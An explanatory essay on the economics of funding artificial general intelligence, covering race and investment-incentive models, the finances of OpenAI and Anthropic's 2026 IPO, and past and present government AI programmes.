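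A consolation prize increases spending. If the leader could also win a lesser prize worth $200 billion, with its chance of winning capped at 50%, it could tolerate $100 billion more in total spending. Companies that fail to build AGI may still have a better chatbot or programming assistant, so revenue from such products along the way can strengthen the incentive to aim for AGI even if customers have no interest in AGI.

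### Moving first to avoid coming second

A race can also make a company release a system that it would otherwise hold back. The financial economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets most of its value V while the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

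- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A company with a rival compares the leader's payoff with the follower's. Both payoffs include the disaster, so it cancels out, and each company would rather deploy than let the other go first once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). A company with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Between these two thresholds, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

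The following table uses invented figures of $100 billion for I, 50% for π and $1 trillion for D.

| Follower's share of the value | Value at which a company deploys to avoid coming second | Value at which deployment is worthwhile in itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 billion | $1,200 billion |
| 25% | $400 billion | $1,600 billion |
| 40% | $1,000 billion | $2,000 billion |
| 45% | $2,000 billion | $2,182 billion |

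A larger disaster would raise only the figures in the last column, so in Tan's model it widens the suicide region instead of deterring anyone. Sharing the prize shrinks the region. With these figures, it disappears when the follower gets about 45.5% of the value, and at 50% neither company has any reason to hurry. Tan assumes the follower's share is close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner military and economic dominance.

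Tan also assumes that if one company waits, the other will deploy with the same risk of disaster. If the rival would wait too, holding back avoids the disaster and D matters again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says the results differ because their model covers a choice made before the race starts, while his covers a race already under way. He also concedes that a leader could reasonably wait if it had reliable evidence that its rival was far behind.

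A company that believes it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it estimates its own chance of avoiding disaster at 60% and its rival's at 50%, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, going first is worth an extra $100 billion. The company then has both benevolent and financial reasons to go first, and two rivals can each believe they are the safer one.

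### A firm that might destroy the value of money

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller considered a company whose AGI could earn trillions for its investors or bring about a "singularity" that makes money worthless. He explained his reasoning in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He said the company might fail, make its investors rich, or cause a "Foom", in which an AGI improves itself so rapidly that it ends scarcity, creates a world without money or exterminates humanity.

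A self-interested investor can ignore the risk of a Foom when choosing between shares, because a Foom would make every other investment worthless too. Suppose a company's project has a 10% chance of riches and a 90% chance of ordinary failure. The company then adopts a more reckless plan, which keeps the 10% chance of riches but has a 10% chance of ordinary failure and an 80% chance of a Foom. Among the outcomes in which money still matters, the chance of riches has risen from 10% to 50%, so the reckless plan is the better investment even though it is no more likely to succeed.

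The interviewer pointed out that investors could refuse to fund AGI development. Miller answered that each investor should ask how much their own money changes the chance of a catastrophe. Usually it changes the chance very little, since other investors would take their place and another company would probably pursue AGI anyway. Tan's rivals reason the same way when they treat the disaster as a risk they face whatever they do.

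In a reply printed with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely. Miller had imagined a single public company that builds the whole system and succeeds before anyone can react. Hanson expected many firms to compete to supply small parts of the product, with each innovation adding only a little. He also thought an ambitious project was more likely to come from a private company, usually run by a controlling shareholder who would consider that money might lose its value. But a controlling shareholder who expects a rival to build AGI anyway has much the same reason to go ahead as Miller's small investor. Miller accepted that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a Foom (a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's intelligence) is sufficiently unlikely, but he still saw a significant chance of one.

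### Several close rivals

The industry so far looks more like Hanson's description than Miller's, at least in the number of competitors. In 2025 Aguirre listed general systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, most of them backed by a much larger company. In contest results published by Ficek and colleagues in 2026, general models from two Chinese companies were almost level on the university problems. When OpenAI paused work on its most capable models that September, it complained of a real competitive disadvantage, which suggests that it did not have an unassailable lead.

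A single winner could still emerge later. One of several close competitors could quickly pull ahead if it built a system that greatly accelerated its own research and kept the improvements secret. An investor who gives that possibility a 5% chance may still find it worth paying for, because the prize would be so large. But multiplying a monopolist's profits by the chance that any company builds AGI, rather than by that 5%, would greatly overstate the expected return to any one company.

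With several close rivals, k is probably small and customers get most of the value. But competition can also reduce N, the return from staying out. Suppose a search company expects to lose $200 billion in profits if it has no general model of its own, and nothing if it has one. N is then minus $200 billion, and spending $100 billion on a general model is worthwhile even if the model earns nothing. The company's rivals may be making the same calculation, so each can have a strong incentive to invest even though they would be richer as a group if nobody did.

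## What private investment has paid for

As recently as 2020, most projects that set out to build AGI were small. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to find every active project in 2017 and counted 45. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the search in 2020 and counted 72 (*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*).

### The field before the boom

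Fitzgerald and colleagues searched research papers, websites, news articles and databases of start-ups and computer code. They counted projects that were working towards AGI and had shown some public activity in the previous three years. Teams that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, were included only if they said they were aiming for AGI. The count therefore covers work aimed at AGI but leaves out much research relevant to it.

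The rise from 45 to 72 projects is weak evidence of growth, because the second search was wider. Using the new methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 70 projects had been active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of these had stopped and 15 others had started.

About half of the 72 projects were in private companies, and universities had the next largest group. Most were small or medium-sized, but the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation projects in Switzerland.

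Few of the surveyed projects gave profit as a goal, and more than half said they wanted to benefit humanity, but many planned to sell AGI as a product. The researchers recorded only explicitly stated goals, so a company that planned to sell AGI but spoke only of curing disease was counted as humanitarian. The survey is therefore better evidence of how founders described their aims than of why anyone funded them.

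### From donors to shareholders

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. DeepMind wanted to build general intelligence and had no significant product on the market. But Google also gained a team of sought-after researchers who could improve its existing products, so not all of the price was a bet on AGI.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never cover the chips and salaries it needed to grow. They created a profit-making subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025, when it reorganised the subsidiary as a company with ordinary shares.

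Investors judged AGI developers mainly on their research until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which they could also look at sales. Two months later, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. By the middle of 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) describes the two funding rounds that raised about two-thirds of this, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May.

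### Data centres and OpenAI

The largest sums come from companies that were already rich. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected their combined capital expenditure in 2026 to be $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon's share was about $220 billion and Microsoft's about $170 billion, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Most of this spending is AGI-relevant at best, because the companies rent much of their computing power to customers who want to store files, run websites or use existing AI models, and Amazon's total includes warehouses.

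OpenAI does not publish full accounts. Its finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, compared with $6 billion in 2024. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that the figure was close to $70 billion. OpenAI's planned spending on computing power is much larger than its revenue. The plans include the $500 billion Stargate project, and Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

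These figures overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice. If Amazon buys chips and rents them to an AI developer, the chips appear in Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent appears in the developer's costs.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic provided much better evidence on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). It added third-quarter results on 2 November. The following table, in billions of dollars, combines figures from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* with an estimate of third-quarter compute costs. The estimate is based on Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which reported that compute costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, over nine months.

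| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | 2.33 | 8.95 | about 9.8 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Net loss | 13 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, roughly five times its revenue. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, not cash spending. Most of the charge came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $100 million with the right to exchange the loan for 10 million shares, each worth $10. If the share price rises to $50, the note is worth $500 million, and accounting rules require the company to record the extra $400 million as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. When the investor takes the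 shares, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the company.

This kind of loss grows when investors become more optimistic. As Anthropic's valuation rose, its charge grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025.

The operating loss is a better measure of what the business costs to run. Anthropic's was $693 million in the first half of 2026, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The company also earned over $1 billion in interest in those six months (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*), so some of its income came from money investors had already given it.

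Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third. Revenue grew by 47% between the two quarters, after growing by more than 140% in the quarter before, but compute costs grew faster. The company spent more on computing power from July to September than in the previous six months, partly because it bought extra capacity at short notice.

### Contracts for future computing power

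By the end of September, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion in the coming years, almost all of it on computing power. The Standard reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, the company would take in about $68 billion over the same period, and it would also have to pay salaries and other bills.

Anthropic can get out of some of these contracts. From 2027, for example, it can cancel a lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice. But it has to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could go bankrupt if it planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and revenue grew only fivefold.

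Promises on this scale are good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect enormous demand for AI, since they would lose the company if they were badly wrong. The promises are weaker evidence that the managers expect AGI, because a company could sign the same contracts if it believed that AI would remain a tool for programmers and office workers but that nearly every firm would buy it.

Some critics call these arrangements circular because the companies that invest in Anthropic also sell to it. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and they had promised up to $35 billion more between them if Anthropic met certain conditions. Even the full $76 billion would cover only about a third of the $224.5 billion that Anthropic has to pay them. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other investors. But AGI is not the only reason for Amazon and Google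 to invest, because they can profit from renting out chips even if Anthropic never builds it.

### The share offering

Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering (IPO) on 18 November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested the week before. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO. Six technology companies, including Google's parent and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At the IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares due to employees. That was less than the $2 trillion investors had discussed in early October, but trading opened the next day at $111.50, which raised the value to around $2 trillion.

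Investors could have justified the offer price without believing in AGI. If they expected Anthropic to become a mature company worth 25 times its annual profit, it would have to earn $60 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. At a 30% profit margin, that would require annual sales of $200 billion, about three times the third-quarter rate. It would need more if growth took many years, because investors want a return for waiting. According to Mint, Anthropic suggested in the prospectus that its opportunity was the $40 trillion of work that the world's "knowledge workers" did in 2025. Sales of $200 billion would be 0.5% of that, and AI that helped those workers without replacing them might bring in that much.

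The buyers gained little control. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a trust set up to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure new systems were safe and not to give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors paid a high price for shares in a company whose founders could decide to sacrifice profit for safety. They may have doubted that the founders would do so, or thought the company would be very profitable anyway.

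### Research or customer service

Anthropic runs all its computing as a single pool and does not disclose how it allocates it between research and customers, but its accounts allow an estimate. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $640 million to provide free access to Claude. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that this leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

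Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it could supply. It was therefore turning away sales while using most of its computing power for other things. In the first half of the year, it earned almost $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent serving customers. Moving $1 billion of computing power from research to customers would probably have earned less than $7 billion, because Anthropic might have had to lower its prices to sell that much more. But the lost sales were probably worth several times what the computing power cost.

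This is better evidence than the size of Anthropic's revenue because the company had a profitable alternative. However, research also produces the models that Anthropic later sells. Customers use Claude more when a new version comes out, and Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that it needed frequent releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company with no interest in AGI might therefore have made the same choice to keep its customers.

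The two-thirds figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share of Anthropic's compute that was AGI-directed, because some of that compute went to minor improvements and everyday use by staff. Nobody outside the company can separate these uses from more ambitious work. The AGI-directed share of the four largest spenders' capital expenditure is likely even smaller, since they build data centres for many purposes and tenants.

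### AI that improves AI

Anthropic's prospectus includes an aim that is hard to explain as ordinary product development. After reading the document closely, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", in which AI systems build better AI systems. He writes that Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is his interpretation of a long legal document, and he follows the company closely and has strong opinions about it.

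Anthropic's warnings to investors support part of his reading. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company said models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to test them properly. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning does not prove that they plan to do what it describes. But Anthropic has already gone some of the way towards having its models build their successors. It says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. In the amended prospectus, it said it was considering requiring people to review decisions in some of its research and development.

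Writing code is only part of AI research, and a system could be excellent at AI research without being able to do most other cognitive work. Still, a company that automated its research could develop other abilities more cheaply, including those that AGI requires. If Mowshowitz is right about the plan, the distinction between AGI-directed and commercial spending becomes less useful, because Anthropic would be pursuing very general AI to keep its customers.

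### Companies with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case because it had no chatbot for investors to fund, and its founders said they would release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence. Investors put in $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of about $5 billion, and a reported $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

Investors did not have to think the company would probably succeed, either. In the worked example above, a developer that kept 5% of the value of its system's work earned $3 trillion over ten years. If Safe Superintelligence could earn that much, a 1.1% chance of success would have justified a price of $32 billion, before allowing for delay and the extra money it would have to raise. If it kept only 0.5% of the value, the chance would have had to be about 11%. Investors might also have hoped to sell their shares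 to somebody more optimistic, or expected a large company to buy the team, much as Google bought DeepMind.

The $3 billion is only about 2% of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2026. But an investor who wants AGI has good reason to prefer a developer with products, because its shares keep some value if AGI never arrives. The difference in funding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that few investors will pay for AGI alone.

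### AGI as marketing

These figures make it possible to test the AI Now Institute's objection that the promise of AGI sustains investment in AI. If the objection is right, some of the money is evidence only of effective marketing.

Some organisations have used the term loosely. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and they left these out of their list of 72. The objection also applies more to Safe Superintelligence than to most companies, because its investors can rely only on the founders' promise and reputations.

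The idea that companies talk about AGI only to raise money fits Anthropic less well. The company had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so investors did not need a story about AGI to see why it might be valuable. It also spent heavily on the research it talks about, using computing power that it could have put to more profitable use, at least in the short term.

Anthropic did not sell its shares mainly by promising AGI either. Its prospectus mentioned an "age of miracles", but Mowshowitz thought that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible, and that it played down both the danger of its technology and what it would give up for safety. This suggests Anthropic expected public investors to care more about customers and costs than about AGI. The $40 trillion opportunity is closer to what the AI Now Institute has in mind, because hardly any company could earn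 more than a small fraction of it.

The objection is most convincing for spending that current sales cannot support, such as OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments. Investors who expected AI to remain a useful office tool might have refused to finance so much, or they might have financed it because they expected sales to keep doubling. No published accounts show whether investors were counting on that growth or on AI becoming more than an office tool.

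### The October sell-off

In late October 2026, shareholders showed how much they cared about ordinary results. On 29 October, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, erasing about $500 billion of market value on the worst day in the company's history. Amazon's fell by about 7% later that day. CNA's *Anthropic says revenue surged 1100 per cent ahead of IPO* attributes the wider fall in technology shares to worries that companies were investing huge sums without clear enough signs of a return.

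Amazon's free cash flow is one reason for the worry. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. Chittum reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Amazon can spend more cash than it brings in for some time, but only by using its savings, borrowing or selling shares.

Alphabet's share price also fell for another reason. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but revenue from Google Search grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI was drawing people away from search. Much like the search company in the earlier example, Alphabet therefore has a strong reason to keep spending on AI even while its share price falls.

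Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% in the same week, although it too was spending heavily on data centres. Revenue from its cloud business, Azure, had grown by 48%, and Microsoft said customers still wanted more than it could supply. Three weeks later, investors paid more for Anthropic than it had first asked. Investors were evidently still willing to pay for AI when sales were growing fast enough, and a fall lasting a few days is weak evidence that they will soon stop.

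Large technology companies paid for the first years of the AI boom out of free cash flow, but they have lately turned to debt and share sales, according to The National. Anthropic depends on borrowing too, some of it by other companies. In one kind of deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover most of the debt if something goes wrong. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus.

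Shareholders would share in the gains from AGI, but lenders get back no more than the loan and interest, however well the project goes. A small chance of an enormous success is therefore worth almost nothing to lenders, who care more about whether ordinary customers will pay enough to cover the rent on the chips. As developers borrow more, they have to rely less on hopes of AGI and more on sales. Anthropic has warned that its partners may be unable to raise the money for chips it has already arranged to rent, in which case it could run short of computing power even if its own shareholders were willing to keep investing.

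## Government programmes for artificial intelligence

Unlike lenders and shareholders, a government can pay for AI that never earns it money, because it collects taxes regardless and can count benefits that would not appear in a company's accounts.

### Why a state might pay

One such benefit is military. An army gains from a better weapon even though it isn't paid for winning, and it gains most when its rival has nothing comparable.

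Governments also have a reason to fund basic research, which earns a company little because anyone can use the results. Suppose a new programming method would cost $100 million to discover and would be worth $1 billion in total to its users. A company that could keep 5% of that value would lose $50 million. A government would still benefit from funding the work if its citizens and firms gained more than $100 million, even if foreigners copied the method and got the rest of the value.

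Governments also fear depending on foreign suppliers. In Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that many people, including many Japanese, thought Japan's industrial success had relied too much on imported science and technology. The United States later had a similar worry about Japan. Roland (2002) recounts in *Strategic Computing* how Japanese companies sold memory chips in America below cost until American production had almost disappeared, then cut their output. The price soared, and American supercomputer makers had nowhere else to buy. A government that remembers such an episode may pay for a domestic AI model even if a foreign one is better and cheaper. But it could avoid dependence by copying an existing model, so this fear is a weaker reason to be first to AGI than military rivalry is.

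### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build a new kind of computer, the successor to four generations based on valves, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. According to *Aim of the Project*, a statement by ICOT, the institute that ran the work, the computer would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. It would use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a list of parents and their children and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it could find all the grandparents. The planners hoped that such a machine would eventually work out what its user wanted and do it. They also hoped for influence abroad, and expected the project to give Japan "bargaining power" (quoted in Creative Computing, 1984).

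Japan's Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The engineers built five models of a machine that ran many processors at once, one with 512, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who had co-written an alarmed book about the project in 1983, later helped to evaluate it. The machines reached the planned speed of about 150 million logical inferences a second, and the software for programming them was excellent, but the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The Japanese computer makers that had lent staff to the project lost interest because it gave their customers little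 they could use and relied on Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream.

By June 1992 the ministry was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. According to a New York Times report from that month, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the computer industry had moved in a different direction while the project kept to its original plan. The ministry had planned a ten-year project, but it ran for about eleven. It still trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considered the spread of new knowledge its most important result, which is what one would expect of basic research that no company had reason to fund alone.

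Japan's Fifth Generation project had its largest effect on other governments' budgets. It cost less than $40 million a year, but it frightened several competitors that were as rich as Japan or richer into spending money of their own. European delegates left its opening conference thinking that Japan might come to lead the world in computers, as Treleaven recounts in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. The European Commission responded with a research programme called ESPRIT, and Britain with one called Alvey.

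### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States responded through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent an extra sum of just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing. Roland writes that the intended machine would run ten billion instructions a second to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". DARPA planned the work as a pyramid, with better chips at the bottom, faster computers above them, AI software above those and machine intelligence at the top.

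DARPA wanted a general machine, but its director, Robert Cooper, did not believe that Congress would pay for general technology with no particular use. He therefore promised three specialised products: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and software to help the navy manage battles.

The navy got two planning systems that it used extensively. By 1989 a speech-recognition program could understand a vocabulary of 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, and in 1990 the army used another program to plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. DARPA also showed that computers with very many processors could work. But it cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Researchers could not get computers to interpret camera images reliably, and expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, never became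 the general reasoning tool that the rest of the plan needed. Few civilian products had followed by 2003, according to John Alic's review *Computer technology* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. About 90% of the computers sold by the programme's best-known manufacturer, Thinking Machines, had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors.

Strategic Computing's funding for machine intelligence faded before the programme ended. Congress's deficit cuts of the mid-1980s fell heavily on the programme because President Reagan had protected his missile-defence programme. One manager then cut spending on AI, and another, Stephen Squires, concentrated on building a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. Software had fallen far behind the machines, so he looked for problems that suited them, such as forecasting the weather. Government agencies built a new programme around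 this work, called High Performance Computing. The White House asked for $638 million for it in 1992, only $149 million more than the agencies already spent. Roland writes that almost nobody noticed when Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993.

By then, the programme's remaining supporters had also lost two of their best arguments, both based on fears that had helped to win its funding. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and America's lead over Japan in AI had grown. Roland does not blame the programme's end on either change.

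### When a state would start to race

In 2020 states seemed to have little reason to try again. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, explained this by asking how much money could speed up progress. They use "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a research problem into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the American government could have spent 40% of national income on nuclear weapons and probably still have had no bomb in 1935, because nobody knew which parts to pay for. By 1942 physicists did know, so more money could speed up the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AGI a "runway".

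A state's incentive to fund a crash programme depends partly on how much the programme would raise its chance of building AGI first, so the incentive could change suddenly even if AGI became no more valuable. Suppose the programme costs $400 billion. If it raises the chance by one percentage point, being first must be worth at least $40 trillion to justify the cost. If it raises the chance by 40 points, $1 trillion is enough. Each government would realise that its rival could make the same calculation. Levin and Maas expect this to produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did, and a country with no aggressive plans joins for fear of losing.

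They estimate the size of such a race from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme, each of which took about 0.4% of American output at its peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. They count Strategic Computing as an earlier attempt by a government that wrongly believed it was on the runway. If so, the government still committed relatively little money to it. The programme spent about $100 million a year, roughly a two-hundredth of the $20 billion or so that 0.4% of American output came to at the time.

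Levin and Maas thought AI had most likely not reached the runway. No AI laboratory had attracted even a few billion dollars a year, and there were no persistent rumours of a secret government project. They also allowed that AGI might come from one last cheap discovery, in which case there would be no runway and no point at which states could start racing.

### American spending since 2020

Levin and Maas suggested watching for a sudden, large increase in laboratories' funding, and by that test the runway has come much closer. The four largest technology companies' capital expenditure for 2026 is about nine times the $80 billion that Levin and Maas used for spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they assumed private companies could not afford. Anthropic's computing costs alone have been running at almost half of the $80 billion, although much of this money goes on serving customers.

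The American government has spent much less. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended raising federal spending on AI research outside defence to $32 billion a year by 2026. The government requested about $3.3 billion for 2025. The Pentagon requested more, $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which use narrow AI. It has also given OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so it is their customer rather than their competitor.

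The main civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) lists more than 20 challenges in fields that include manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy, but not AGI.

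The department had already awarded $320 million for the mission, bringing the total to about $613 million. That is closer to the cost of a large physics experiment than to the cost of a race for AGI. According to Levin and Maas, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build. Little of the $613 million is new. Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that most of it comes from the department's regular budget, including money for work that its Office of Science was already funding.

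The 2027 budget request follows the same pattern. FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy asked Congress for $1.2 billion to build several AI supercomputers. The department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* makes AI a primary focus of the Office of Science but would cut the office's budget by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion. Together the two changes would add only about $100 million, although a proposed reorganisation of the department makes the comparison inexact.

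The Department of Energy did ask for much more money overall, but to increase military strength through nuclear weapons rather than general AI. Its *DOE FY 2027 Budget Brief* gives a total of $53.9 billion, up by $4.8 billion. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Winners and Losers in the President's FY2027 Dept. of Energy Budget Request* calculates that the agency in charge of nuclear weapons would gain $7.4 billion and the rest of the department would lose $2.6 billion.

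### Proposals for a government AGI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to give AI companies and data-centre operators long-term contracts, but it did not say how much the programme would cost. In March 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued against such a project because they thought China would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it, which would leave the United States less secure.

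Congress has not published a budget for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In December 2025 it told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study where advanced AI, including AGI, was heading. This much cheaper step suggests that legislators took the possibility of AGI seriously but were not ready to pay for a project to build it.

A secret AGI project is possible but would be hard to hide at this scale. The Manhattan Project could build its own factories in remote places, whereas an AGI project would need huge numbers of advanced chips from a few manufacturers whose other customers are already short of them.

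### China, Europe, Japan and South Korea

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is the clearest example of a state-backed organisation with AGI as its goal. In April 2023 the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, but *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Officials who use the word may therefore mean something closer to a capable chatbot than to a machine that matches people at most cognitive work.

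China's largest funds have broader aims. A national fund for the AI industry started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), partly from an existing state fund for computer chips. In March the government announced a venture fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over 20 years, including private money. That fund will also invest in other fields, such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy.

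In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Companies and investors were to provide €150 billion, and the Commission said its own first contributions would come from existing programmes. The plan includes €20 billion for a few very large data centres. The Commission has described the next generation of models as a step towards AGI, but the data centres would also be available for many other uses.

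Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion, in public support for chips and AI by the 2030 fiscal year. The support includes loans and guarantees as well as grants, and much of it is for manufacturing chips.

South Korea's programme for domestic models is smaller and more precise. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to share about 530 billion won, or $400 million, in computing power, data and other help, and planned to eliminate the weakest in stages. It asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. A target that allows the models to trail existing ones makes more sense for a country that wants to be able to manage if foreign companies cut it off than for one racing to be first.

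### Public and private money

The table compares these programmes with the capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. The conversions into dollars are approximate.

| Programme | Amount | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission awards and funding call | $0.6 billion | From December 2025 | Mostly the Energy Department's regular budget |
| US Energy Department AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | 2027, if Congress agrees | Public, alongside a $1.1 billion cut to science |
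| China's national AI industry fund | $8 billion | Several years | State, partly from an existing chip fund |
| European Union's InvestAI | $230 billion | Several years | Three-quarters private |
| Japan's support for chips and AI | $65 billion | To fiscal 2030 | Public, including loans and guarantees |
| South Korea's domestic models | $0.4 billion | To 2027 | Public |
| Four companies' capital expenditure | $720–740 billion | 2026 alone | Private |

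The public programmes in the table total about $130 billion over several years, excluding the private part of InvestAI. The four companies spend that much in a little over two months. The comparison leaves out China's venture fund and military budgets, and the companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

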